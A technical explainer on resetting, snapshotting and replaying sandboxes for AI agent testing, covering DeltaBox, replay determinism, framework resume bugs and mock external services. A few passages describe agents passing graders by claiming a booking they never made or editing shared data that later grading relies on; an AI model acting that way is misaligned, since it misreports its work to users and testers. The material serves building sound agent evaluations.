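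*DeltaBox* notes that some widely used agent software restores files without restoring running programs. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two systems for agents that write code, undo code changes with Git, which stores earlier versions of files but doesn't affect running processes. To get the correct memory back, the software has to start over and repeat every earlier action. In DeltaBox's tests, this took an average of 14.2 seconds per rollback. Copying the files accounted for 4% of that time, restarting the program and reloading its data for 45%, and repeating the actions for 51%.

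Saving a process and its files isn't enough if the two copies date from different moments. CRIU normally stops a process after saving it, but has an option to leave it running. Its manual, as published by Debian, calls this option "pretty dangerous" because the process may delete or change files that the saved copy needs. The manual advises users who choose the option to take a snapshot of the file system at the same time.

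WebArena's reset avoids all of these mismatches because deleting the container stops every program in it, and the new programs read their data from the restored files. Mismatches become a problem when a tester wants to keep some programs running to save time, or wants to return to the middle of a task.

### How DeltaBox saves only the changes

Some agents go back to earlier points many times during one task. In a tree search, the agent tries an action, scores the result, then returns to a promising earlier point and tries something else. Each return requires a rollback, and the system has to save the state after almost every action in case the agent returns to it.

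*DeltaBox*, by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, reports that one step in a coding agent's searches changed an average of 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the files. Systems that copy the whole state at every step therefore spend most of their time copying unchanged data. DeltaBox combines two mechanisms that save only the changes.

DeltaFS handles files by modifying Linux's built-in layered file system, which normally fixes its stack of layers when it starts. Changing the stack would normally require closing every open file, and restarting the program that held those files took 0.4 to 17 seconds in DeltaBox's tests. DeltaFS can change the stack while programs are using it. To save the files, it makes the current writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top. To roll back, it switches to the stack recorded at the earlier point and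 adds a new empty layer. The switch takes 0.19 milliseconds, no matter how far back it goes.

After a switch, a file that is already open could still lead a program to the wrong layer. DeltaFS therefore numbers each switch and checks the number whenever a program uses a file. If the number is out of date, DeltaFS finds the right version of the file first. It also uses a disk format that copies changes in 4-kilobyte blocks, for the same reason as WebServ.

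DeltaCR handles memory. After each action, the worker process, which carries out the agent's actions inside the sandbox, copies itself with a standard Linux operation called *fork*. The two processes share memory until one changes something, so copying takes only a few milliseconds. DeltaCR freezes the copy and keeps it as a template. To roll back, it ends the current worker and forks a new one from the template. It also has CRIU write a copy to disk in the background, in case the template has to be removed to free memory.

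A coordinator synchronizes the two mechanisms. It saves the state only when the worker has finished an action and is waiting for the next command, so the saved files and memory come from the same moment. After a rollback, it waits until the matching files are in place before sending commands to the restored worker. A separate process holds the connections to the language model, because copying a half-finished network exchange would cause errors.

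The researchers compared DeltaBox with five other ways of saving and restoring both files and memory, including E2B and CubeSandbox, two systems that run agents in virtual machines.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and repeat all commands | 313 ms, once per search | 14,221 ms |
| Copy the files and use CRIU for memory | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Firecracker snapshots with a layered disk | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
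| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save the state, but this causes no delay because it happens while the language model generates its next action. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if the template is no longer in memory. The virtual machine systems spend much of their time on work that DeltaBox avoids. CubeSandbox, for example, spends 84% of its saving time on the memory of the whole machine.

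Across complete searches, saving and restoring took 39 to 51% of total running time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox.

### Where the DeltaBox figures apply

These figures come from replays of recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems described earlier. The comparison of total running time covered 12 searches by Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model. Each search ran for 30 rounds, averaging about 26 saves and 28 rollbacks. An agent that changes more of its memory or files at each step would benefit less.

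The share of time DeltaBox saves also depends on the speed of the model. At the average times above, a search with E2B spends about 40 seconds saving and restoring. If that is around 40% of the total, the model and its actions took only about a minute. If a slower model needed ten minutes for the same search, those 40 seconds would be about 6% of the total, and DeltaBox could save no more than that.

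A tester who resets only between trials gains even less. Restoring an E2B snapshot before each of fifty trials of the shop task takes about 21 seconds in total, and DeltaBox would reduce this to about a tenth of a second. This saving is negligible if each trial lasts several minutes.

Faster copying matters more for tests that fork many sandboxes from one point, such as the staged estimates of rare failures in the previous section. DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies of a running process, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy. It was 10 to 25 times faster than the other two systems when the timing covered the whole operation, until every copy had checked that it had inherited the right data.

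DeltaBox can also clean up after software tests in the middle of a trial. Running the shop's tests leaves temporary files and stored results, which could affect the agent's next step. It can save the state before the tests, record the test outcome, and roll back, so only the outcome remains.

This speed requires more memory. With no limit on the number of templates, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 saves. DeltaBox can reduce this by removing old templates or by not saving after commands that only read files, which made up 77% of the steps in one test. To return to one of these unsaved steps, it restores the last full copy and reruns the read-only commands that followed it.

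DeltaBox also isolates copies less strongly than E2B or CubeSandbox, which typically give each copy its own virtual machine. It runs many copies in one virtual machine, where they share an operating system kernel, and it saves and separates only the files in the task's folder. If an agent changes a file elsewhere, a rollback doesn't undo the change, and agents in other copies can see it. A tester would have to put everything the agent may change in that folder or prevent it from writing elsewhere. Changes to remote databases also remain after a rollback, whereas Guo and colleagues' system tries to repair them.

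### Comparing methods with the same agent

DAPLab's StateFork gives an agent four operations: build an environment, run a command, save a snapshot and restore it. The operations stay the same whether the reset method is Docker, CRIU, Firecracker or one of several others, so a tester can compare methods without rewriting the agent. DAPLab also built its own method, Waypoint, which saves changed files, running processes and the terminal session.

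A reset must also restore the terminal session, which is easy to overlook. An agent that works through typed commands may move to another folder, start a background job, or set a variable that later commands rely on. In the shop task, such a variable might point programs to the test copy of the customer database. Preserving this context requires restoring both the shell's memory and the terminal device that an interactive shell is attached to. Many sandboxes avoid this difficulty by opening a new terminal for every command, but then folder changes and variables don't last from one command to the next.

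DAPLab compared the methods on TerminalBench's command-line tasks. As a baseline, it ran the agent 20 times on each task from a clean start and kept the best attempt. This solved just under 30% of the tasks and took more than two hours. DAPLab then ran the agent with the same tree search under each of three reset methods.

| Method | What it restores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Files | About the same as 20 clean attempts |
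| Podman (another container system) with CRIU | Files and process memory | Worse than Docker |
| Waypoint | Files, process memory and the terminal session | Matched the 20 attempts in under 10 minutes, then solved more tasks |

The method that restored files and memory did worse than the one that restored only files. DAPLab says this was because saving took longer, which left less time for the search, and because the missing terminal session confused the agent. The published results don't show how much each contributed. DAPLab also developed the winning method, and its report gives no final score for Waypoint and no estimate of how much the results would vary if the test were repeated.

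An incomplete restore could do more harm in a safety test than in a search, because a search can abandon a branch that goes wrong, while a tester counts it as a failure. If the tester forks a hundred copies of the shop task from a snapshot that lost the variable for the test database, every copy will start with the same fault. Some agents may then report that the customer doesn't exist or change a record in the wrong database, and the tester will blame the agents for errors the snapshot caused.

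## Replaying a run and why it rarely repeats exactly

A snapshot returns a sandbox to an earlier moment, but it does not determine what happens next. Suppose a tester restores the shop task to the point just before the agent looks up the customer. The files, database and programs are the same, but the agent may open a different record this time because the snapshot does not fix the model's next answer. Replay is meant to reproduce the steps that followed as well as the starting point. This helps a tester study one strange failure, but measuring how often that failure happens requires new runs.

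### What an exact repeat requires

Engineers who build crash-tolerant systems worked out the conditions for an exact repeat long before there were AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes the piecewise deterministic assumption, which divides a program's run into intervals. Each interval begins with an event that the program's own state does not determine, such as the arrival of a message, and everything up to the next such event follows from the state and that event. The assumption is that the recovery software can identify all of these events and log enough information to reproduce each one. If so, the software can restart the program from an earlier saved state, replay the events in their original order, and restore the exact state the program had before the crash, even if it never saved that state.

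To reproduce a run, a log must record the order of requests as well as their contents. Suppose two requests reach the shop's database at almost the same time. One sets the amount owed to $70, and the other adds a $5 late fee. The customer ends up owing $75 if the fee comes second and $70 if it comes first.

An agent's run contains at least five kinds of unpredictable event.

| Event | Example in the shop task | What the recorder must keep |
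|---|---|---|
| Clock reading | The shop's code checks whether the order is recent enough for a refund | The time that the clock returned |
| Random number | The shop's software creates a reference number for the refund | The number, or the state of the generator that produced it |
| Network message | Stripe replies to the refund request | The full reply and its place in the sequence |
| Process scheduling | The operating system runs a background job before the test server, or after it | The order in which the programs ran |
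| Model output | The agent opens one customer's record and not another's | The text of every model reply |

If the log omits even one event, everything the replay does after that point can be wrong. Elnozahy and colleagues note that some recovery software logs only messages, so it can't replay a run that also depends on interrupts, the signals that make a program stop what it is doing.

Recorders for agents usually work at a coarser level. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) logs the inputs and outputs of model calls, tool calls and the harness's decisions about which step comes next, but not what happens inside a tool. If the refund tool reads the clock or a database and the recorded input doesn't include what it read, running the tool again may give a different result. In a team, several agents may be waiting for each other's results, so the recorder in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also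 stores the order of exchanges and which ones depended on which others.

### Why a restored copy can misbehave

Computers usually produce random numbers with a generator, a program that starts from a number called a seed and calculates a long sequence that looks random. A snapshot of memory includes the generator's current state, so two copies started from that snapshot may produce the same numbers. This helps replay but harms any program that needs its numbers to be secret or unique.

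In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) demonstrated the problem in web browsers. They opened a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and visited a secure website. Then they restored the snapshot and visited a different one. A browser should choose a new secret for each encrypted connection, but Firefox sent the same secret to both websites in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. Whoever ran the first website could have decrypted the connection to the second. Moving the mouse by 100 pixels after each restore prevented this, because Firefox added fresh randomness after every 100 mouse events. Ristenpart and Yilek also recovered the secret signing key of an Apache web server, since two signatures made with the same random number reveal the key. Their attacks needed memory snapshots and did not seem to work with disk snapshots alone.

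In a private sandbox, collisions are more likely than attacks. If a tester starts fifty copies of the shop's server from one snapshot, all fifty may give their first refund the same reference number. If the copies share one mock payment service, it may accept the first refund and reject the other 49 as duplicates.

Ristenpart and Yilek's remedy, called hedging, mixes each random number with the message and keys before using it, so two different messages get different numbers even when the generator repeats. Another approach is to notify the restored machine that it is a copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* describes a 128-bit identifier that changes whenever someone clones a virtual machine or returns it to an earlier state. Linux reseeds its kernel's generator when this identifier changes. However, Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022) warned that all other generators and stored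 identifiers were still identical after cloning. NetBSD's *acpivmgenid(4)* describes an additional counter that advances after a clone so that applications can detect when to reseed.

Notification can also come too late. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) calls the mechanism "slightly racy", meaning a program may draw a random number before reseeding. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) pairs the identifier with a way for programs to mark memory that the system must wipe when it suspends the machine, so a copy never receives the old secret.

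Reseeding the random number generator helps a tester who forks a sandbox to see different outcomes, but it prevents an exact replay. To replay a run exactly, the tester has to log the random numbers and supply them again. Neither measure affects the model's choices if the model runs on a provider's servers, because the snapshot doesn't include those servers.

Clocks and network connections cause simpler faults. If the tester takes a snapshot on Monday and restores it on Thursday, the machine's clock may start from Monday and then jump three days when it synchronizes. A login that lasts an hour can be valid for one command and expired for the next, and a job scheduled for Tuesday night may start at once. If a database on another machine has closed its connection to the shop's server since Monday, the first query will fail. Unless the server was written carefully enough to reconnect, it returns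 an error, and the agent uses its first few steps to investigate a fault that the restore created.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model calculates a score for every token that could come next. Above temperature 0, the software draws one at random, favouring those with high scores. Hydari and Iqbal point out in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that even this draw is repeatable if the model, the input text, the settings, the random number generator's state and the arithmetic are all the same. Temperature 0 removes the draw, but the arithmetic can still differ between runs.

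Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1.

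Sums inside a model vary mainly because a model server processes requests from different users together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of the scores that the shop's agent depends on. Many engineers had assumed that the sums vary because thousands of processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the main cause. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), every result was identical.

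*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences matter when the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities. After one token changes, every later token may change too, because the model reads its own earlier output. That would explain pairs of trials like the one Bjarnason and colleagues found, which began with the same 93 tokens but ended with opposite results.

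Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

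Making output repeatable slows generation. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the improved repeatable version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used model server, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) presents a method with less overhead for servers on which only some requests need to be repeatable. It generates text with the fast routines, checks the tokens of those requests, and rolls back when it finds a mismatch.

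Factors other than batch size can also change answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and found that answers could still depend on whether the server had reused calculations from an earlier request with the same opening text. This is especially likely to affect agents, because each step usually resends the whole history with a little added at the end. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter answers, particularly in models that write out long reasoning.

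A tester who runs a model privately can control most of these conditions. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, repeated its answers exactly. With a provider's model, the tester can't control the batches, hardware or updates. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, therefore doesn't guarantee that asking a remote model again will reproduce its answers. The dependable way to repeat an answer is to store it and play it back.

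### When the agent leaves the recording

When a replay uses the model's recorded answers, the model makes no decisions. To see how a live agent behaves, a tester can replay only the environment's recorded replies and let the model choose its actions. This works until the agent makes a request that isn't in the recording.

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) built test environments this way from 29 real websites. Each recording contains the pages, their scripts and images, and the server's responses to the browser. Because the browser runs the recorded scripts, an agent can still scroll, open menus or pick any date in a calendar that works entirely within the page. The benchmark includes only short tasks of this kind, which a person could finish in 20 actions or fewer. If the agent does something that needs an unrecorded response, the replay server displays an error.

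Suppose the shop's tester records a session on the website where staff manage orders. The tester searches for the customer's surname, opens the order and clicks the refund button. In the replay, the agent searches for the customer's email address instead. This would work on the real site, but the recording has no response to that search, so the agent gets an error page. From then on, the test measures how the agent copes with a broken website.

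Even an agent that repeats every step can make a request that the recording does not contain. Srivastava and colleagues note that some web addresses contain timestamps, random numbers or session identifiers that change on every visit, so the replay software has to recognize and ignore them. *TimeWarp* (2026) rejects the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, as a test environment partly because it holds only a finite set of recorded states.

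Software that replays tool calls must match each request to a recorded reply. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) compares a short code calculated from the tool's name and arguments, so a search for a different customer does not match. In strict mode, it stops at the first event that differs from the log. Chawla and Koul's system matches by position, so the third call to a tool gets the third recorded reply. It raises an error if the number of calls changes but can miss a change in their order. If an agent looked up the same two customers in the opposite order, matching purely by position would return the wrong customer's details for each request.

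Agents often make different tool calls from those in the recording. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed repeated trials on invented data problems, such as a trade with a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same final decision in all three trials on 84% of the 50 cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On 44% of cases, at least one trial used a tool that another trial never called. A recording of the trial without that tool would have contained no response to the call.

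Some of these differences also affect the outcome. In the negative-price case, Claude quarantined the record in all three trials but called the tool that alerts a person only in the first. A tester who compared only the decisions would have missed this.

If a website calculates its replies instead of playing back recorded ones, an agent can take any route the site allows. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten such sites, each with fixed rules for what every action does, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. This let them line up successful and failed runs and find the last state that both had visited. The drawback is that somebody has to build each site, while a recording can be made by visiting an existing one.

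### Three designs and what each can answer

| Design | Model | Environment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Recorded answers | Recorded replies | What happened, and does the harness still handle the same events in the same way? |
| Environment replay | Live | Recorded replies | What does the agent do when it receives the same information? |
| Restore and choose again | Live | Live, from a snapshot | What else might the agent have done from this point, and how often? |

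Full replay is cheap because it makes no model calls. Chawla and Koul replayed six recorded failures 20 times each and found no differences. The recordings used a fixed program in place of a model, so the result shows that the replay mechanism works but doesn't test it on a real model's varied output.

Full replay cannot show whether a repair to a tool works. In one of the six failures, an agent used the order number as the refund amount. If the tester adds a limit to the refund tool and replays everything, the replay returns the recorded result without running the new code. Chawla and Koul therefore replay the model's request but run the repaired tool live. They tested this method by making 192 small alterations to the safeguards in the six repaired tools. The mixed replay detected 51 of them, including every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through, while full replay detected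 none. Most of the others did not change how the tool handled the one recorded input, so a tester would need more recordings to expose them. Because the live tool has real side effects, Chawla and Koul advise pointing destructive tools at a sandbox.

Environment replay is useful for comparing models or prompts. The shop could give a newer model the same complaint and the same two customer records, and see which customer it chooses. Khatchadourian advises setting a rule in advance for requests that have no recorded reply. Counting these requests as failures would penalize an agent for finding a different route. Excluding trials that contain them would leave only those in which the agent behaved like the recorded one.

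Restoring a state and letting the agent choose again can locate the step that caused a failure. Shah's method repeatedly returns to a step, has the same model decide again, and lets the run continue. Suppose the shop's agent reads the complaint, opens the wrong customer's record, issues the refund and sends the email. The tester runs 20 new trials from just before each step. The agent reaches the right customer in 17 of the trials that start before it reads the complaint and 18 of those that start before it opens the record. It never does so in the trials that start before the refund, which suggests that opening the wrong record caused the failure.

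The first two results are similar because a trial that starts before the complaint also gives the agent a new chance to open the right record. Shah therefore blames the latest step where choosing again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In this example, that step is opening the record, although the refund did the damage. Shah checked the method on simulated runs with a known cause and used mocked tools in the demonstrations. A tester using real software would need a snapshot before each step.

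### Do agent frameworks resume correctly?

Many developers build agents with frameworks, ready-made software that includes the harness. These frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's progress so a run can wait for a person's approval or continue after a crash. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested whether five of these frameworks resume runs correctly.

Khan's six requirements are that a framework should continue from the last recorded point, avoid repeating finished effects, let each branch follow its own answer, save only valid data, use each approval only once, and always make the same recovery decision from the same log. Most of the tests replaced the model with fixed steps, so that any variation had to come from the framework. Khan counted the effects of each step outside the framework's own records.

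| Framework | What Khan found |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Did not repeat finished steps after a pause, but did after a crash; gave a second branch the first branch's answer; saved invalid data |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated finished steps, although the documentation for its checkpoints says it does not |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Resumed correctly with one way of pausing; with another, repeated earlier work, as its documentation warns |
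| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passed the three requirements that Khan tested |

After a crash, CrewAI's checkpoint feature ran the first step again but rebuilt the state from its initial values, so the final total was still correct. Only Khan's counter, which was outside CrewAI, showed that the step had run twice. If the step had issued a refund, the customer would have been paid twice.

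LangGraph's branching error could mislead a tester. Suppose the tester pauses the shop's agent when it asks for approval of the refund, then resumes twice from that checkpoint, once with "yes" and once with "no". LangGraph stores the second answer but continues with the first, so the refund goes ahead in both branches. The tester might report that the agent ignores refusals. Khan reproduced the error in all 80 runs with two Claude models.

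Approvals also failed when several processes resumed the same paused run at once. In one test, 16 processes answered a single approval, and the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten repetitions. LangGraph does not mark an approval as used until the approved step has finished, so a slower step leaves more time for duplicates. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before starting the step. In the repeated tests, one process succeeded and the framework rejected the rest.

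A tester can easily check whether a framework repeats steps when it resumes a run. The tester sets up a trial task in which one step adds a line to a file that the reset does not touch. The tester then kills the run after that step, resumes it from the checkpoint, and counts the lines.

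## Substitutes for external services

The resets described so far work on machines the tester controls. They cannot undo changes an agent makes to external services, such as booking a meeting in Google Calendar or posting a message in Slack. The tester therefore has to choose what will handle the agent's tool calls to these services during a trial.

Testers commonly use a real account that they clean between trials, a replica of the service, a mock with its own database, recorded replies, or replies invented by a language model. Each option in this list keeps less of the real service than the one before it, but most are also easier to reset, which is one reason testers accept the loss. Some companies, such as Stripe, also offer their own test mode.

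### One booking, five substitutes

Suppose the overcharged customer asks the shop for a phone call on Tuesday afternoon. The manager has a meeting from 2:00 to 3:00. The agent should read the manager's calendar, book half an hour at 3:00 and add the customer as a guest. The calendar service should then email the invitation.

| Substitute | What it remembers | How the tester resets it | An agent error it could hide |
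|---|---|---|---|
| Real account | Everything the real service stores | A script deletes old events and adds the 2:00 meeting again | Booking nothing |
| Replica | Everything its own software stores | Replace the container | Leaving out a setting that the real service needs |
| Mock with a database | The kinds of record its author provided for | Restore the database | Sending the customer a second invitation |
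| Recorded replies | Nothing that the agent does | Return to the start of the recording | Booking the same call twice |
| Language model | The text of the exchange so far | Start a new exchange | Booking over the 2:00 meeting |

The weak point of testing with a real account is the cleaning script, which can work only through the service's own interface. Suppose the script finds old bookings by searching for the word "call" in their titles, and one agent has named its event "Refund chat". The script will miss that event. If the next agent books nothing, a grader that checks for any Tuesday event with the customer as a guest will find the leftover event and pass the agent.

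A replica resets completely, but it is often a different product from the real service. The shop can't run Google Calendar privately, so its tester might install an open-source calendar server. Suppose the real service emails guests only when the request includes a setting for it, while the replica always emails them. An agent that omits the setting will succeed in every trial, but in real use the shop's customers won't get emails about their calls.

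A mock with a database can copy the real service's interface more closely than a different product would. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests office agents on mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. Each mock accepts the same requests as the real service, returns the same error codes, and keeps its records in a small database that the tester can save and restore. *Agent-Diff* (2026) gives every run its own set of database tables, copies them before and after the agent works, and deletes them after grading the changes. Its services, which it calls replicas, are newly written programs and so count as mocks here. *I-PTC* (2026) uses ten mocks, including separate work and personal calendars. All ten always return the same results for the same starting state and sequence of calls.

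A mock reproduces only the behavior that its author programmed. The ClawsBench services share no state, so booking a call in the calendar mock doesn't put an invitation in the Gmail mock unless someone links the two. If the agent also emails its own invitation, a customer would receive two messages from the real services, but the Gmail mock would contain only one.

Recorded replies need no cleaning because they don't change. If the agent sends the same booking twice, the replay may return the same confirmation twice, but there is no calendar to show a second event. *Firefly* (2026) uses a language model to match new calls to recorded ones. If the two calls mean the same thing, the model returns the recorded reply unchanged. If they differ in a minor detail, such as the requested file format, it writes a new reply based on the recordings. Otherwise, it returns an error. In tests, 78.9% of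 the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. In a booking, however, 2:00 and 3:00 differ by only one character, and a matcher that treated that difference as minor would confirm a call during the manager's meeting.

A language model can imitate almost any service from a description of its tools, so this substitute takes the least work to build. However, the model may lack an accurate record of the service's state. Suppose the agent books 2:00 without checking the calendar first. If the simulating model hasn't been given the manager's meeting, it has no basis for reporting a clash. When the agent later requests Tuesday's events, the model may return a calendar containing only the new booking. Supplying a starting calendar helps, but the model must still track every change. *Gecko* (2026) uses a separate component to update a description of the task's state as the agent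 works.

### The mock that reports success and stores nothing

The quickest mock to write returns "confirmed" and an event number for every valid booking but stores nothing, so an agent that checks whether its booking was saved can look worse than one that doesn't check.

Suppose two agents book the call at 3:00. The first reports success and stops. The second rereads the calendar, finds no call, and books it again. A grader that reads only the transcripts will pass the first agent and may penalize the second for a duplicate booking, although the shop would want an agent that checks its work. A grader that inspects the stored events will fail both.

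*WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents on automatically generated services. The system includes a check that would catch this fault. After each test call that should change something, it looks for the change in the database and in later reads. A tester can do a similar check by hand by listing Tuesday's events, booking the call, listing them again, resetting the mock, and listing them a third time. The call should appear only in the second list.

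This check won't detect a mock that accepts requests the real service would refuse. The tester also needs to send requests of that kind, such as one to create an event that ends before it starts, and confirm that the mock refuses them.

### Real accounts in MCPMark and Toolathlon

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) presents 127 tasks that agents carry out through MCP. The tester hosts the files, databases and browser pages, but the agent uses the official remote interfaces for Notion, which stores shared notes and tables, and GitHub, which hosts code. Each task starts from one of 38 prepared states, such as a filled-in Notion template or a code repository with a realistic history. When the agent finishes, a script checks the result and the software resets the environment.

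The tester can put a local database's original data back directly, but has to reset Notion through its interface, for instance by deleting the changed page and copying the template again. This restores what the next agent needs to read, but it cannot recall notifications already sent, give back requests that counted towards a usage limit, or undo changes Notion has made to its software since the last trial.

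Wu and colleagues also found that most models did better on local services than on remote ones. GPT-5 at medium effort solved 76% of the database tasks and 58% of the file tasks, but 48% of the GitHub tasks and 42% of the Notion tasks. The researchers attribute this to models seeing more local services in training, because those are easier to simulate. If they are right, a tester who replaces an unfamiliar remote service with a familiar local one will overestimate the agent. The comparison can't establish their explanation, because the tasks also differ between services, and GPT-5 scored only 43% on the local browser tasks.

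*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) presents Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications that combines real accounts with replicas. It uses the remote services for Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Notion, but replaces Gmail with Poste.io, a mail server that runs in a container, where a script can create dozens of accounts. A realistic inbox contains hundreds of messages from different senders, so reproducing one in Gmail would require hundreds of Google accounts for every tester, and somebody would have to restore the inbox before each run. For similar reasons, Toolathlon replaces Shopify with WooCommerce, open-source software for online shops.

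A script or a folder of files sets up the starting state for two thirds of Toolathlon's tasks. Resetting a container can remove everything that earlier agents did, but resetting a remote account removes only what the script's author thought of. Each task runs in its own container, which let Li and colleagues finish all 108 tasks in about 70 minutes by running ten at once. Separate containers keep the agents' files apart, but two agents logged in to the same Google account would still see each other's bookings, so they would need to use separate calendars or run at different times.

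Some Toolathlon tasks have answers that change over time, such as the current shareholders of the chip company NVIDIA. Resetting the sandbox cannot keep these answers constant, so the grading script looks up the current answer and compares the agent's result with it.

### Pinned containers in MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,000 tasks with 36 MCP servers. Each server runs in a container that is pinned to an exact version and restarted between tasks. However, an MCP server often only translates between the agent and an external service. Restarting the container resets the server and its local files, but a Notion table or Slack channel it connects to stays as the last agent left it.

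One example task asks for the advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate in a Notion table. The stored answer names three campaigns, tied at 15%. If an agent had permission to edit the table and changed one of those rates, the stored answer would be wrong for every later agent, and restarting the containers would not undo the edit.

Changes by the service's owner have the same effect. Bandi and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot from May 2026 and expect a few tasks to become impossible or trivial as the live services change. They plan to publish new scores when they detect this. But live services also expose their agents to real usage limits, temporary errors, and results that arrive one page at a time, which a mock might leave out.

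MCP-Atlas grades only the agent's final answer, by comparing it with a list of facts. This suits research questions, where an agent can reach the same answer by many good routes. It would not suit the calendar task, because an agent could pass by writing that it had booked the call at 3:00 without booking anything. It also can't detect whether an agent changed somebody's data on the way to the right answer.

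### Shared services and private data in WEFT

Lu and colleagues found with WebServ that starting a separate copy of every service for every trial uses a lot of memory. MegaMCP, by Mao and colleagues, lets many runs share the program that provides a service while keeping each run's data separate. For example, fifty agents can add events to the same calendar program, and each will see only its own.

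MegaMCP does this in four steps:

1. It stores a fixed starting database for each service in the task.
2. It gives each run a private copy-on-write clone of that database.
3. It connects every request to the database of the run that sent it.
4. It saves snapshots during the run, so the tester can retry a step or fork several attempts from the same state.

MegaMCP used 95.7% less memory when 50 runs shared one process than it would have if each run had its own. In a test with 100 tasks, the median time to the first tool call fell from 10.5 to 4.8 seconds. MegaMCP also keeps the first and last versions of each database and a full list of tool calls, so a grader can see what changed and which call changed it.

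Sharing a process creates a new way for trials to affect each other. If the calendar program kept a list of recent bookings in its own memory, one agent could see another's booking even though their databases were separate. MegaMCP scans each program for such effects before allowing it to share a process, and isolates programs that have them more strongly. A crash can also lose recent changes, because MegaMCP saves them in the background, shortly after they happen, and reloads the latest saved version after a crash. An agent might therefore receive a confirmation for a booking that the reloaded database doesn't contain.

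WEFT leaves less behind than the other three benchmarks because it controls all of the data, but it also contains less of the real services. Mao and colleagues had a language-model agent write 8,172 MCP servers, with 64,755 tools, from public documentation. Their checks test whether each server does what its specification requires. If Google Calendar does something that its documentation omits, the generated version will probably not do it.

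Indirect evidence suggests that practice on these substitute services is useful elsewhere. Mao and colleagues repaired faults in the services, tasks and graders over three rounds, then trained a model on the results. Tool errors in the training examples fell from 1.76% to 0.96% of calls, and the model's score on a verified version of Toolathlon rose by 5.25 points. Part of this gain may come from the repairs to the tasks and graders rather than from more accurate services.

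### How realistic are invented replies?

Safety testing with model-simulated tools began with ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). ToolEmu uses one language model to generate the tools' replies and another to evaluate whether the agent did something dangerous. Developers can therefore test an agent with a simulated bank account or door lock without building either one. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be valid failures that could happen in the real world.

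By that measure, about three in ten reported failures are not real. This is acceptable if the aim is to find problems worth investigating, since a person can check each one, but it is more serious if the tester reports the failure rate itself. The figure also covers only failures that ToolEmu identified, so it does not measure how many real ones the simulation missed.

Later projects used simulated tools for training as well as testing. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) lists several, including ZeroSearch, which replaces a search engine with a language model, and GTM, which trains a model specifically to imitate tools. It also describes a second approach, used by systems such as EnvScaler and WEFT, in which language models write ordinary programs and databases. These programs may still contain the model's mistakes, but they repeat the same mistakes every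 time, so a tester can find and fix them, whereas a model that invents each reply can make a new mistake in every trial.

Researchers have also begun to test the simulators themselves. *EnvSimBench* (2026) records what happens when an agent uses a working program, then gives a language model one state and one action at a time and has it predict the next state and the reply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares simulated command-line output with real output, and forbids a simulator to invent anything that contradicts information it already has. But the simulator has no access to the real machine, so a simulated calendar could return a consistent, believable schedule for Tuesday that doesn't match the manager's real one.

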